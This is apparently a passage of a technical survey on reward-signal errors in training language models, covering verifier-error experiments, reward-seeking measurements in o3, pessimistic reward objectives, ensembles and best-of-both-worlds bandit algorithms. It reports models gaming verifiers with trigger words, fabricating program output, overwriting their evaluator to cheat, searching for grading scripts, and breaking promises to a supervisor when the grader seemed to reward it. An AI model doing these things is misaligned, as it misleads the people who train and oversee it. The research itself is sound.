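Each run had one kind of error. Some runs flipped verdicts at random. Others rejected right answers with a common formatting mark, accepted wrong answers close to the true value, or accepted any answer with a particular word in it. Afterwards, the models answered 500 new questions, 16 times each.

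| What the verifier did wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% | normal |
| Accepted half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejected half of right answers at random | 84.1% | about 80% | delay |
| Rejected right answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
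| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models could avoid them. Once the formatting mark stopped earning rewards, the models dropped it and then learned as usual. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which was nearly all of them at first. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language-detection software to misclassify them. Both then improved, but later than they otherwise would have. If a verifier rejects every answer to some type of question, however, the model can't avoid the error and so can't learn that type at all.

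The plateaus follow from how GRPO computes advantages. When near misses earned full reward, the false-positive rate rose almost to 1 within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer in a group then got the same reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stopped. The models trained with "Certainly" still did mostly correct arithmetic after writing the word. Qwen trained this way never became reliable at the arithmetic, but with 16 attempts per question it solved 90.0% of the questions, compared with 91.0% after training without reward errors.

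The word "python" led the models to write something that looked like a Python program and then make up its output, since they couldn't run it. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one model gave −33.0534. The verifier accepted such answers, and no one can detect a verifier's errors from its feedback alone.

The outcomes were similar with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, but they changed with a version of Qwen that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. This model never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect. However, accepting near misses, which only stalled the other models, made this one collapse at most of the tolerances tested.

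### Which triggers are dangerous?

A model could collect the "python" reward safely by adding the word to a correct solution. The models instead learned the whole style of answer in which the word usually appears. Egashira and colleagues therefore measure how good that style is. The *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$ is

$$C(t)=\operatorname{mean}\{A^*(y):\ y\text{ contains }t\},$$

where $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that answer $y$ would have under a perfect verifier. If half of all answers are right, right answers have $A^*=1$ and wrong ones $A^*=-1$. A phrase whose answers are right 70% of the time then has a conditional advantage of 0.4, and one whose answers are right 30% of the time has −0.4.

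They tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate training run for each. Every phrase occurred in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Share correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
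| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Triggers associated with right answers tend to spread even if they start out rare, because training for correctness also makes them more common. They then cause a plateau. If a trigger is associated with wrong answers, the result depends on how common it is. "Let me verify" was rare enough for correct answers to displace it. "Reason step by", a fragment of the instructions given with each question, was common enough to spread, and the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. The two phrases have nearly the same conditional advantage, but "Reason step by" was roughly twice as common, and it caused total failure while "Let me verify" did no damage.

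The outcome also depends on how often the trigger is falsely rewarded. When "python" received its false reward 80% of the time, training was badly delayed but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error.

Egashira and colleagues also tried using a perfect verifier on some of the steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to delay progress where it would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most of these runs, the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The imperfect verifier then rewarded every output, which gave the models nothing to learn from, so all further progress came from the steps with the perfect verifier.

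### Why a smaller error region did more harm

Egashira and colleagues found a case where reducing a verifier's errors made the final training results worse, especially for OLMo. Under the random-noise model, the results should have improved, because a verifier that makes fewer errors has a higher $J$. They took the verifier that accepts near misses on both sides of the true value and removed half of its error region, so that it accepted near misses only above the true value or, in other runs, only below it. The old verifier also accepted every wrong answer that the new one accepts, and the new one had a lower initial false-positive rate.

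Suppose the true answer is 100 and the model's answers fall within 8 of the value it aims for. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, aiming at 100 always earns the reward. If it accepts only 100 to 110, a model that aims at 100 misses the reward about half the time because its answer is slightly too low. Aiming at 105 earns the reward more often, although 105 is wrong. The one-sided region therefore trains the model to overestimate, whereas the symmetric region only lets it stay imprecise. Egashira and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that one-sided errors push the model steadily in one direction. The index $J$ doesn't capture this difference because it counts errors regardless of where they lie.

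### Leaky tests that did little damage

The errors in these experiments were planted, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that occur naturally in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks. MBPP has about three tests per task, so some wrong programs pass. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 tasks with either the original tests or the MBPP+ tests as the reward, using five runs of 400 steps for each.

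The leaky tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. The model trained on them scored only 0.20 points worse on held-out tasks graded with the extra tests. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse, well within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang set before the experiment. About half of the false positives were real bugs. Most of the others came from faults in the extra tests or in how they were run.

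The share of rewarded programs that were false positives stayed flat during training. On the tasks that produced the most false positives, the untrained model had usually made the same kinds of mistake, so the leaky tests seem to have passed errors the model already made without teaching it new ones. Two other model families gave similar results.

Zhang also predicted, before training, which tasks would reward incorrect programs. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and the task's leakiness was the fraction of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. This score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among the task's rewarded programs during training. On tasks flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. A designer can therefore use a small sample of programs to find which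 tasks need better tests.

This is good evidence that persistent errors don't always lead to disaster. But both versions improved by less than 3 points on the held-out tasks, so even a small loss would be a large share of the gain. Zhang's one-sided 95% bound still allows a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of the gain. The held-out tasks flagged as leaky improved 1.6 points less under the leaky tests, but a few tasks account for most of that difference, and it did not clearly appear in the other model families.

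### What reconciles the studies?

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends mainly on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. This fits the contrast between planted and natural errors. "Certainly" earned a reward on every arithmetic question, so every batch of training could reinforce it. A wrong program that passes the three tests for one MBPP task is usually useless on the other 249. Right and wrong programs that pass also earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong ones when both appear in a group. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed, all the programs that passed were wrong. Training on those groups pushed the model towards mistakes, but the mistakes differed from task to task.

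Scale and length of training can't explain this contrast, because Zhang's study and the one by Egashira and colleagues both used small models and trained for 400 to 500 steps. They may still matter elsewhere. In one study in the survey, researchers gave a judge eight artificial biases, and models took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six of them and never exploited the other two. In another, a model that could overwrite its own evaluator tried and failed, went back to honest attempts, and later succeeded. It ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems. A flat error rate over a few hundred steps is therefore weak evidence about a longer run, though Zhang extended the training to 800 steps and still found no growth.

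Errors that nobody planted can also be reachable on every question. The survey describes a judge that rewarded openings typical of careful reasoning. The model trained against it ended up producing only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. With a different judge, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the model discovered that the judge accepted empty answers. The other five runs used the same judge and did not collapse, so a model may not find even a reachable trigger.

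The examples a model has already seen also affect which exploits it finds. When researchers gave eight models the chance to overwrite the tests, two learned to do it. The researchers then trained six models on a set of examples in which only 1.2% contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters. Evidence from several kinds of verifier supports the broad distinction between reachable and unreachable errors, but the exact thresholds may not carry over to other models.

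### Training can turn a model towards its grader

So far the models have found triggers by chance, but a model that has some idea of what its grader rewards could look for them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training encourages this. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

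This is hard to observe, because a model that tries to satisfy the grader and one that tries to satisfy the user behave identically whenever the grader and the user prefer the same thing. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, saying that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes in the style its documents say the grader prefers, the grader's supposed preferences influence the model more than the users' do.

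The method mostly gave the right answer for models that the team had trained to please a grader, users or company leaders. The team then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence rose during training, though the rise was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The relative influence of users, company leaders and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

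In another experiment, the conflict was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

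In the documents, the company's leaders always preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would earn the reward, and far less honest when it believed dishonesty would. It would have looked like the better model in an evaluation that visibly rewarded honesty. A second test, about falsifying records, gave a similar pattern. These numbers come from implanted beliefs, and the documents may have changed more than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in the coding tests, including that later versions absorb the documents better, and found none adequate.

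Reward-seeking makes an audit before training less reassuring. "Python" was harmless for the model that never wrote it, and Zhang's audit worked because the untrained model's answers already contained the mistakes that later earned rewards. A model that investigates its grader can find grading errors that don't appear in any early sample. In tests designed to detect this behaviour, versions of o3 searched for the grading script or opened it in up to a third of attempts. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the model's own answers at both the start and end of training, and testing judges with inputs designed to fool them.

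## How can a worst-case reward be built into the objective?

A designer who expects training to exploit errors in the measured reward can instead train the system to maximise the lowest reward consistent with the evidence. The range of possible rewards to consider, called the uncertainty set, is hard to choose. It has to cover the errors that matter, but if it covers much else, the system gives up rewards it could safely have had.

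In the simplest set of possible rewards, each action in each state has its own reward interval, and the adversary may pick any value in each interval. Based on the van's records, the reward might be between 4 and 6 for the main road and between 3 and 15 for the shortcut. Rewards add up across trips, so any policy's total is lowest when every reward is at the bottom of its interval. The designer can therefore replace each interval with its lower end and use an ordinary planning method. The van then takes the main road, which guarantees 4 instead of 3, although the midpoint of the shortcut's interval is 9 and the main road's is only 5.

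In episodes of fixed length, the best policy stays the same if every interval extends equally far below its estimate. This kind of caution therefore changes behaviour only if the designer knows that some rewards are less reliable than others.

### When reward errors are linked

If each reward can vary independently within its own interval, the worst case sets every reward to its lowest value at once, which may be impossible. Suppose the delivery firm has a new customer and doesn't know whether the contract pays for speed or for careful handling. Since it pays for one of them, the two rewards can't both be at their lowest.

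| The contract pays for | Fast road | Smooth road |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8 | 4 |
| Careful handling | 0 | 6 |

With independent intervals, the lower ends are 0 for the fast road and 4 for the smooth road, so the van always takes the smooth road and is guaranteed at least 4. But the 0 and the 4 belong to different contracts. If the van takes the fast road on a share $x$ of its trips, it averages $4+4x$ under the first contract and $6-6x$ under the second. The two averages are equal at $x=0.2$, where both are 4.8.

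Grand-Clément shows that this calculation extends to problems with many states, because a policy's return is linear in the reward. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the expected number of times, with later visits discounted, that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. For $K$ candidate rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the best guarantee solves

$$\max_{\mu,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\le\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,K,$$

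where $\mu$ must be achievable under the known dynamics. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. One complication is that the best action in a state may now depend on where the van started. The adversary's single choice affects every state, and which candidate hurts most depends on how often the van will visit each one.

The guarantee of 4.8 assumes that the van cannot react to its payments. If it can, a single trip on the fast road shows which contract applies. This advantage disappears if the adversary may also blend the contracts. A blend of 60% of the first and 40% of the second pays 4.8 on both roads, so the van can learn nothing useful and the guarantee stays at 4.8. Grand-Clément proves the general version for any closed and bounded set that contains all blends of its members.

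### The adversary inside a KL penalty

Many language models learn from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Developers often include a KL penalty, measured from a reference policy $\pi_0$, which is usually the model as it was before this training. For a single state, the objective is

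$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)-\frac1\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence between the two policies, and $1/\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that this objective is already a worst case. It equals the policy's expected reward after an adversary has lowered each reward $r(a)$ by an amount $\Delta(a)$, subject to the limit

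$$\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)}\le 1.$$

They use convex duality, but for one state a short argument is enough. For any $\Delta$ within the limit,

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\Big[\beta\Delta(a)-\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\Big]=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi_0(a)e^{\beta\Delta(a)}}{\pi(a)}\le\log\sum_a\pi_0(a)e^{\beta\Delta(a)}\le 0.$$

The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. So the adversary can never take away more than the penalty. It takes away exactly that much by choosing

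$$\Delta(a)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

which makes every bracket zero and uses up the limit.

Suppose training raises an action's probability from 0.1 to 0.8 and $1/\beta=0.5$. The adversary lowers the reward of that action by $0.5\ln 8\approx1.04$. If there is only one other action, its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and the adversary raises its reward by $0.5\ln4.5\approx0.75$. This policy maximises the penalised objective when the first action's measured reward is 1.79 higher than the other's. The adversary's two changes cancel that difference, so both actions have the same reward in the trained policy's worst case.

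The adversary has to make the increase of 0.75. The limit implies that the cuts, averaged over the reference policy, cannot be positive, so the adversary must offset a cut in one place with an increase elsewhere in the same state. Correcting an exploitable error, however, often takes only cuts. For example, a verifier that accepts any answer containing "python" gives some answers too much reward and none too little. The true reward is therefore outside the adversary's set at every penalty strength.

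A weaker guarantee still holds. If the measured reward exceeds the true reward of each action $a$ by $\Delta(a)$, the true expected reward is at least the penalised objective minus $\frac1\beta\log\sum_a\pi_0(a)e^{\beta\Delta(a)}$. With $1/\beta=0.5$, an excess of 1 on an answer that the reference policy $\pi_0$ gives one time in ten lowers the guarantee by 0.25. An excess of 10 on an answer it gives one time in a thousand lowers the guarantee by 6.5. The penalty therefore protects well against small, common errors but poorly against large, rare ones.

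The adversary's limit also doesn't depend on the evidence behind a score. If two answers have the same probabilities before and after training, the adversary lowers their rewards by the same amount, even if the reward model learned from thousands of examples like one of them and none like the other. Whether a policy counts as robust depends on how the designer writes the objective. A bonus for randomness (entropy) produces the same policy as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, but Brekelmans and colleagues show that the adversary matching the entropy bonus only raises rewards. The equivalence between a KL penalty and an adversary is correct, but it is a poor reason to trust the penalty against the mistakes of a particular reward model.

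### Rewards the designer may have meant

A more direct approach is to list the rewards that might be the true one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proposed a way to do this. A designer writes a reward with certain training environments in mind, so the written reward is good evidence of what the designer wants there and weak evidence about anything those environments lack. The method assumes that a designer who wants $r$ writes $\tilde r$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha V(\pi_{\tilde r};\,r)}$, where $\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy that $\tilde r$ produces in the training environments and $\alpha$ measures the designer's competence. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. The system then samples rewards according to these probabilities and plans for the worst one in the sample.

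In the running example, a robot learns to cross grass and dirt, then meets lava, which was not on any training map. The written reward was never tuned for lava, so the candidate rewards range from treating it as harmless to treating it as terrible. The cautious robot therefore goes around the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally might walk straight through.

Taking the minimum over candidate rewards only makes sense if they are all measured from the same zero. Suppose the careful-handling contract also pays a flat 10 per trip on either road. The difference in pay between the roads is unchanged under each contract, but the careful-handling contract is now never the worse of the two, so the worst-case planner moves from 20% fast trips to 100%. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) deals with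 the same problem in a setting without a separate reward model. Several policies trained on the preference data each imply a reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ (here $\beta$ itself is the penalty's strength). Before taking the minimum, the method subtracts from each implied reward its average on other data for the same prompt.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also get candidates by training several reward models and combining their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), Coste and colleagues used ensembles of three to ten models to compare the mean score, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the last two, which are pessimistic, reduced *reward hacking*, where the score rises but the answers don't really improve.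 Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions in *Helping or Herding?*, but also found that the models shared some failures. The minimum could do worse than the mean when the ensemble was too small or its members were too similar.

Another weakness of the minimum is that it is taken separately for each answer, so it ignores how errors in different answers' rewards are related. In the example of the two contracts, if one reward model gave the rewards in the first row of the table and another gave those in the second, the minimum would be 0 for the fast road and 4 for the smooth one. The van would again take only the smooth road, with a guarantee of 4 instead of 4.8.

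Hahami and colleagues show that a single adversary underlies all three rules. It may shift weight towards the less favourable models, but pays a price $\kappa$ for each unit of KL divergence from equal weights. For an ensemble of $n$ models with scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the resulting reward is

$$\tilde r=-\kappa\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-r_i/\kappa}\Big).$$

When the penalty $\kappa$ for changing the weights is very high, the weights stay equal and the formula gives the mean score. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score, so the formula gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes $m-\sigma^2/(2\kappa)$, which is the variance rule.

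Scores in a real ensemble may not be normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 5 and the other two score it 0, so the mean and variance are both 4. At $\kappa=1$, the exact formula gives 1.6 and the variance rule gives 2. At $\kappa=0.4$, the exact formula gives 0.6, while the variance rule gives −1, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, because finer features of the distribution are hard to estimate from so few models. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. Their paper is theoretical and does not establish which rule trains better models.

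### Limiting regret instead of protecting value

Worst-case value can also be the wrong target. In the contract example, the van can earn at most 8 if the contract pays for speed and 6 if it pays for careful handling. If a share $x$ of its trips are fast, it falls short of these maximums by $4-4x$ and $6x$, respectively. The larger shortfall is smallest at $x=0.4$, where both are 2.4. Adding a flat payment of 10 under one contract doesn't change this answer, because it raises the van's actual and best possible earnings equally.

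*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies this idea to language models. For each prompt, an adversary may change the reward model's scores by a total of $\delta$, divided in any way among the possible answers. Suppose there are three answers with scores 5, 4 and 0, and $\delta=2$. The policy with the highest worst-case value gives the top two answers a probability of 0.5 each. The adversary does the most damage by lowering the score of the most likely answer, so this policy splits its probability and mostly ignores which of the two scored higher. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives the top answer a probability of 0.75 and the second 0.25.

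Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the value policy if the reward model ranks the answers correctly. In this example, if the scores are accurate, the regret policy earns 4.75 and the value policy earns 4.5. But if the top answer is worthless and its score of 5 is an error, the regret policy earns 1 and the value policy earns 2. An exploitable error usually violates the theorem's condition because it puts a bad answer at the top of the ranking.

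To use the idea in training, they add a bonus to sampled answers that score well but that the model rarely gives, and let $\delta$ grow as the model moves away from its starting point. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters against one reward model and tracked its progress with a larger, held-out one. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of comparisons between answers. For each method, the table gives the highest held-out reward it reached and the training reward at that point. The held-out reward is given as an improvement over the untrained model, averaged over five runs.

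| Method | Peak held-out reward | Training reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Ensemble, variance rule | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Worst-case regret, simple version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| PPO, no protection | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO, no protection | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |

Both ensembles and the worst-case value method did worse than unprotected training, so caution about rewards can do more harm than the errors it guards against. The full regret method did best, but the simple version, which gives the whole bonus to a single sampled answer, did worse than plain GRPO. Much of the full method's gain therefore comes from the details of the algorithm, not from the choice of regret alone.

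No method in the test used a KL penalty, so there is no comparison with the most common safeguard. The training and held-out reward models both come from the DeBERTa family, and if they made the same mistake, exploiting it would look like progress. The researchers also used the held-out model to set $\delta$ and tune other settings, which gave the regret method some indirect access to the measure used to judge it.

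### Errors that every model shares

If ten reward models all give a worthless answer 5, the mean is 5, the minimum is 5 and the variance is zero, so every ensemble rule approves it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u_j$. If these are independent, the average of $J$ judges has an error with variance

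$$\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Adding more judges shrinks only the second term. Disagreement between judges also depends only on $u$, so the judges may agree closely and all be wrong.

No analysis of the scores alone can reveal the error that the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by 3, the scores are the same as if the answer were better by 3 and the judges were right. When errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, $J$ judges are equivalent to only $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At $\rho=0.5$, that is fewer than two independent judges, however many there are. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

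Another of their audits tested whether a pessimistic rule helps to select correct answers. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and five judges scored them. At least one answer was right for about 37% of the problems, so a perfect judge would have picked a right answer that often. The best single judge picked a right answer for 7.5% of the problems, the mean of all five for 10.0%, and the minimum, which is the pessimistic rule, for 10.8%. The differences between the rules were well within the margin of error. On average, a single judge did 2.8 percentage points worse than the full panel, so using several judges helped slightly, but how their scores were combined made little difference.

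Training exploits shared errors more than selecting from 32 answers does. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on maths problems, with a reward based on how confidently an evaluator would say "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the model evaluated itself, its accuracy rose and then collapsed while the reward kept rising. Its solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

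The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model learned empty forms of reasoning that most evaluators accepted. Using the lowest verdict instead of the average might have blocked the forms that even one evaluator rejected, but the researchers did not try this. The evaluators came from different developers, so choosing evaluators from different sources is not enough to rule out a shared weakness.

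Outside information worked better. Showing the evaluator the true answer in 1% of its prompts greatly reduced the problem in self-evaluation, and when it saw the answer in 10% of prompts, accuracy stayed stable. Egashira and colleagues needed a perfect verifier on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse, so the amount of outside information required varies between set-ups.

The other constructions also fail to protect against errors that all the candidate rewards share. If no candidate in inverse reward design penalizes lava, the worst-case reward doesn't either. A set centred on one reward model's scores contains the true reward only if $\delta$ is at least as large as the model's error. A KL penalty doesn't depend on disagreement between models, so it still slows the exploitation of a shared error, but it also slows real improvement.

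Checking for shared errors requires a measure of quality that does not share them, which is hard to find outside maths and code. Afrin and Shihab compared two possible measures, both held-out judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

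## Can a learner avoid choosing between random and adversarial rewards?

A designer who builds a worst-case reward has to choose the uncertainty set in advance. A learner that acts many times and sees its reward each time can instead adapt to the rewards as they arrive. *Best-of-both-worlds* algorithms achieve nearly the lowest possible regret on both random and adversarial rewards, without advance information about which kind they face.

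Most of this work concerns the bandit, the one-state problem from the first section. Its $K$ actions are called *arms*. Suppose the delivery firm's fleet makes a million trips between the same two districts. Each trip takes either the main road or the back road, and earns 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 if it is late. If the rewards are random, each trip has a 60% chance of being on time on the main road and a 50% chance on the back road, so the gap $\Delta$ between the roads' average rewards is 0.1.

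### The price of a wrong guess

UCB1, a standard algorithm for random rewards, adds a margin to each road's average reward so far and picks the road with the higher total. The margin shrinks as a road gets more trips. Under UCB1, the fleet tries the back road on the order of $(\ln T)/\Delta^2$ times in $T$ trips. Each of these trips yields $\Delta$ less reward on average than one on the better road, so the regret grows as $(\ln T)/\Delta$, which is essentially the best possible.

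UCB1 makes no random choices, so an adversary who knows the algorithm can predict which road it will take next. If the adversary makes that road late and the other one punctual on every trip, the fleet gets a total reward of 0. Exactly one road would have given a reward of 1 on each trip, so always taking the road that was better overall would have earned at least 500,000.

Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial rewards, prevents this by choosing a road at random, with a higher probability for the road with the better estimated record. Its regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{TK\ln K}$ whatever the rewards are, and later algorithms reduced this to $\sqrt{KT}$. But the original Exp3 also has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ when the rewards are random, as Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) point out in *The best of both worlds*.

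With constants left out, the amounts at stake for the fleet are:

| | Regret over a million trips |
|---|---|
| Random rewards, suitable algorithm: $(\ln T)/\Delta$ | 138 |
| Adversarial rewards, suitable algorithm: $\sqrt{2T}$ | 1,414 |
| Always taking the worse road: $\Delta T$ | 100,000 |

Over a million trips, guarding against an adversary who isn't there makes about 1,300 more parcels late, while wrongly assuming that the rewards are random can make 100,000 or more late. In the first section's example, a worst-case planner lost 4 a day for as long as the van stayed on the main road. A learner's loss per trip shrinks towards zero, so it loses much less by being cautious. Knowing that rewards are random also helps less when the gap is small. At $\Delta=0.01$, $(\ln T)/\Delta$ is 1,382, almost the same as the adversarial figure.

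### Testing whether the rewards look random

Bubeck and Slivkins asked whether one algorithm could have both guarantees. Their algorithm starts in a mode designed for random rewards and switches permanently to a version of Exp3 if the data stop looking random. They explain it with a simplified version for two arms and an adversary who fixes all rewards in advance.

The tests compare two estimates of each road's average reward. One is the plain average over the trips that used the road. The other is an *importance-weighted* average, which divides each reward by the probability of having chosen that road. If the back road had a 5% chance of being chosen and the parcel sent that way arrived on time, the algorithm records a reward of 20. It records 0 whenever the fleet took the main road. Individual entries are far too high or too low, but on average they equal the back road's reward in every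 round, including rounds when no van used it.

The simplified algorithm has three phases, where $C$ is a constant of order $\ln T$:

1. **Explore.** Choose each road with probability 1/2 until the two weighted averages differ by at least $24C/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ trips. Call the length of this phase $\tau$.
2. **Exploit.** Mostly take the road that looks better, but take the other with probability $\tau/(2t)$. If exploration lasted 10,000 trips, this probability is 5% at trip 100,000 and 0.5% at trip 1,000,000.
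3. **Switch if a test fails.** After each trip in the exploitation phase, check that the better road's lead is still between $8C/\sqrt{\tau}$ and $40C/\sqrt{\tau}$, and that the two estimates for each road roughly agree. If not, run the adversarial algorithm from then on.

Comparing the plain and weighted averages can reveal a change that is not apparent from the plain averages alone. The fleet takes the back road less and less often, so early rounds are overrepresented in that road's plain average, while the weighted average gives every round equal weight. If the back road improves later, its weighted average rises faster than its plain average.

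The tests must be loose enough for random rewards to pass, even though the fleet seldom samples the back road, and strict enough that an adversary who keeps passing them can't cause much regret. Bubeck and Slivkins prove that tests can meet both requirements. Their simplified algorithm has regret of order $(\ln T)^3/\Delta$ on random rewards and $\sqrt{T}(\ln T)^2$ on adversarial ones. The full version works with any number of arms $K$ and, when $K$ is fixed, reduces the regret on random rewards to order $(\ln T)^2/\Delta$.

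These guarantees are for very long runs. If $C$ were exactly $\ln T$, the exploration phase would need about 11 million trips to detect a gap of 0.1, so the fleet would still be choosing at random at the end of its million trips. Bubeck and Slivkins call their solution "no more (and no less) than a theoretical proof of concept".

Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, reduced the regret on random rewards to order $(\ln T)/\Delta$. To keep regret this low, the algorithm can rarely try the back road, so each test uses little data and is often wrong. The algorithm therefore switches only after a number of positive tests proportional to $\ln T$.

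One weakness is that the switch is permanent. A week of roadworks could leave the algorithm in adversarial mode even if all later rewards were random. According to *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits* (Zhao, Ito and Li, 2025), algorithms of this kind usually lack near-optimal guarantees for rewards that are mostly random with some interference.

### One update for both cases

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, removed the tests altogether. Their algorithm works with losses, here 1 for a late parcel and 0 for a punctual one, and keeps a running total $\hat L_i$ of the estimated losses on each road. At trip $t$ it does the following:

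1. Choose the probabilities $w_i$ that minimise
$$\sum_i w_i\hat L_i-2\sqrt t\,\sum_i\sqrt{w_i}.$$
2. Draw a road with these probabilities and observe its loss.
3. Divide the loss by the probability of the chosen road and add the result to that road's total.

The first sum favours the road with the lower estimated loss. The second is largest when the probabilities are equal, so subtracting it favours trying both roads. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

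$$w_i=\frac{t}{(\hat L_i-x)^2},$$

where $x$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

After 10,000 trips with a gap of 0.1, the totals differ by about 1,000 on average, and the formula gives the back road a probability of about 0.8%. After a million trips, the difference is about 100,000 and the probability is 0.01%. The probability is therefore roughly $1/(\Delta^2t)$. Adding this up over $T$ trips gives $(\ln T)/\Delta^2$ trips on the back road and a regret of $(\ln T)/\Delta$, as with UCB1. If the back road becomes better, its total grows more slowly than the main road's, and its probability rises again.

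This works because of the square root in the formula. Zimmert and Seldin consider a family of algorithms with $w_i^\alpha$ in place of $\sqrt{w_i}$, where Exp3 is the limiting case as $\alpha$ approaches 1. On random rewards, $\alpha=1/2$ is the only value that lets the designer make the probability of a worse arm fall at the right rate without knowing the gaps and tuning the formula to them.

### Why the regret limits itself

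Lee and Orabona (2025), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates*, give a short proof that a closely related version of the algorithm adapts. For two roads, let $p_t$ be the expected probability of taking the back road on trip $t$. They show that for any losses between 0 and 1, random or adversarial,

$$\text{regret}\le 16\sum_{t=1}^T\sqrt{\frac{p_t}{t}}.$$

Since $p_t$ is at most 1 and the sum of $1/\sqrt t$ is at most $2\sqrt T$, the regret never exceeds $32\sqrt T$, which is the adversarial guarantee.

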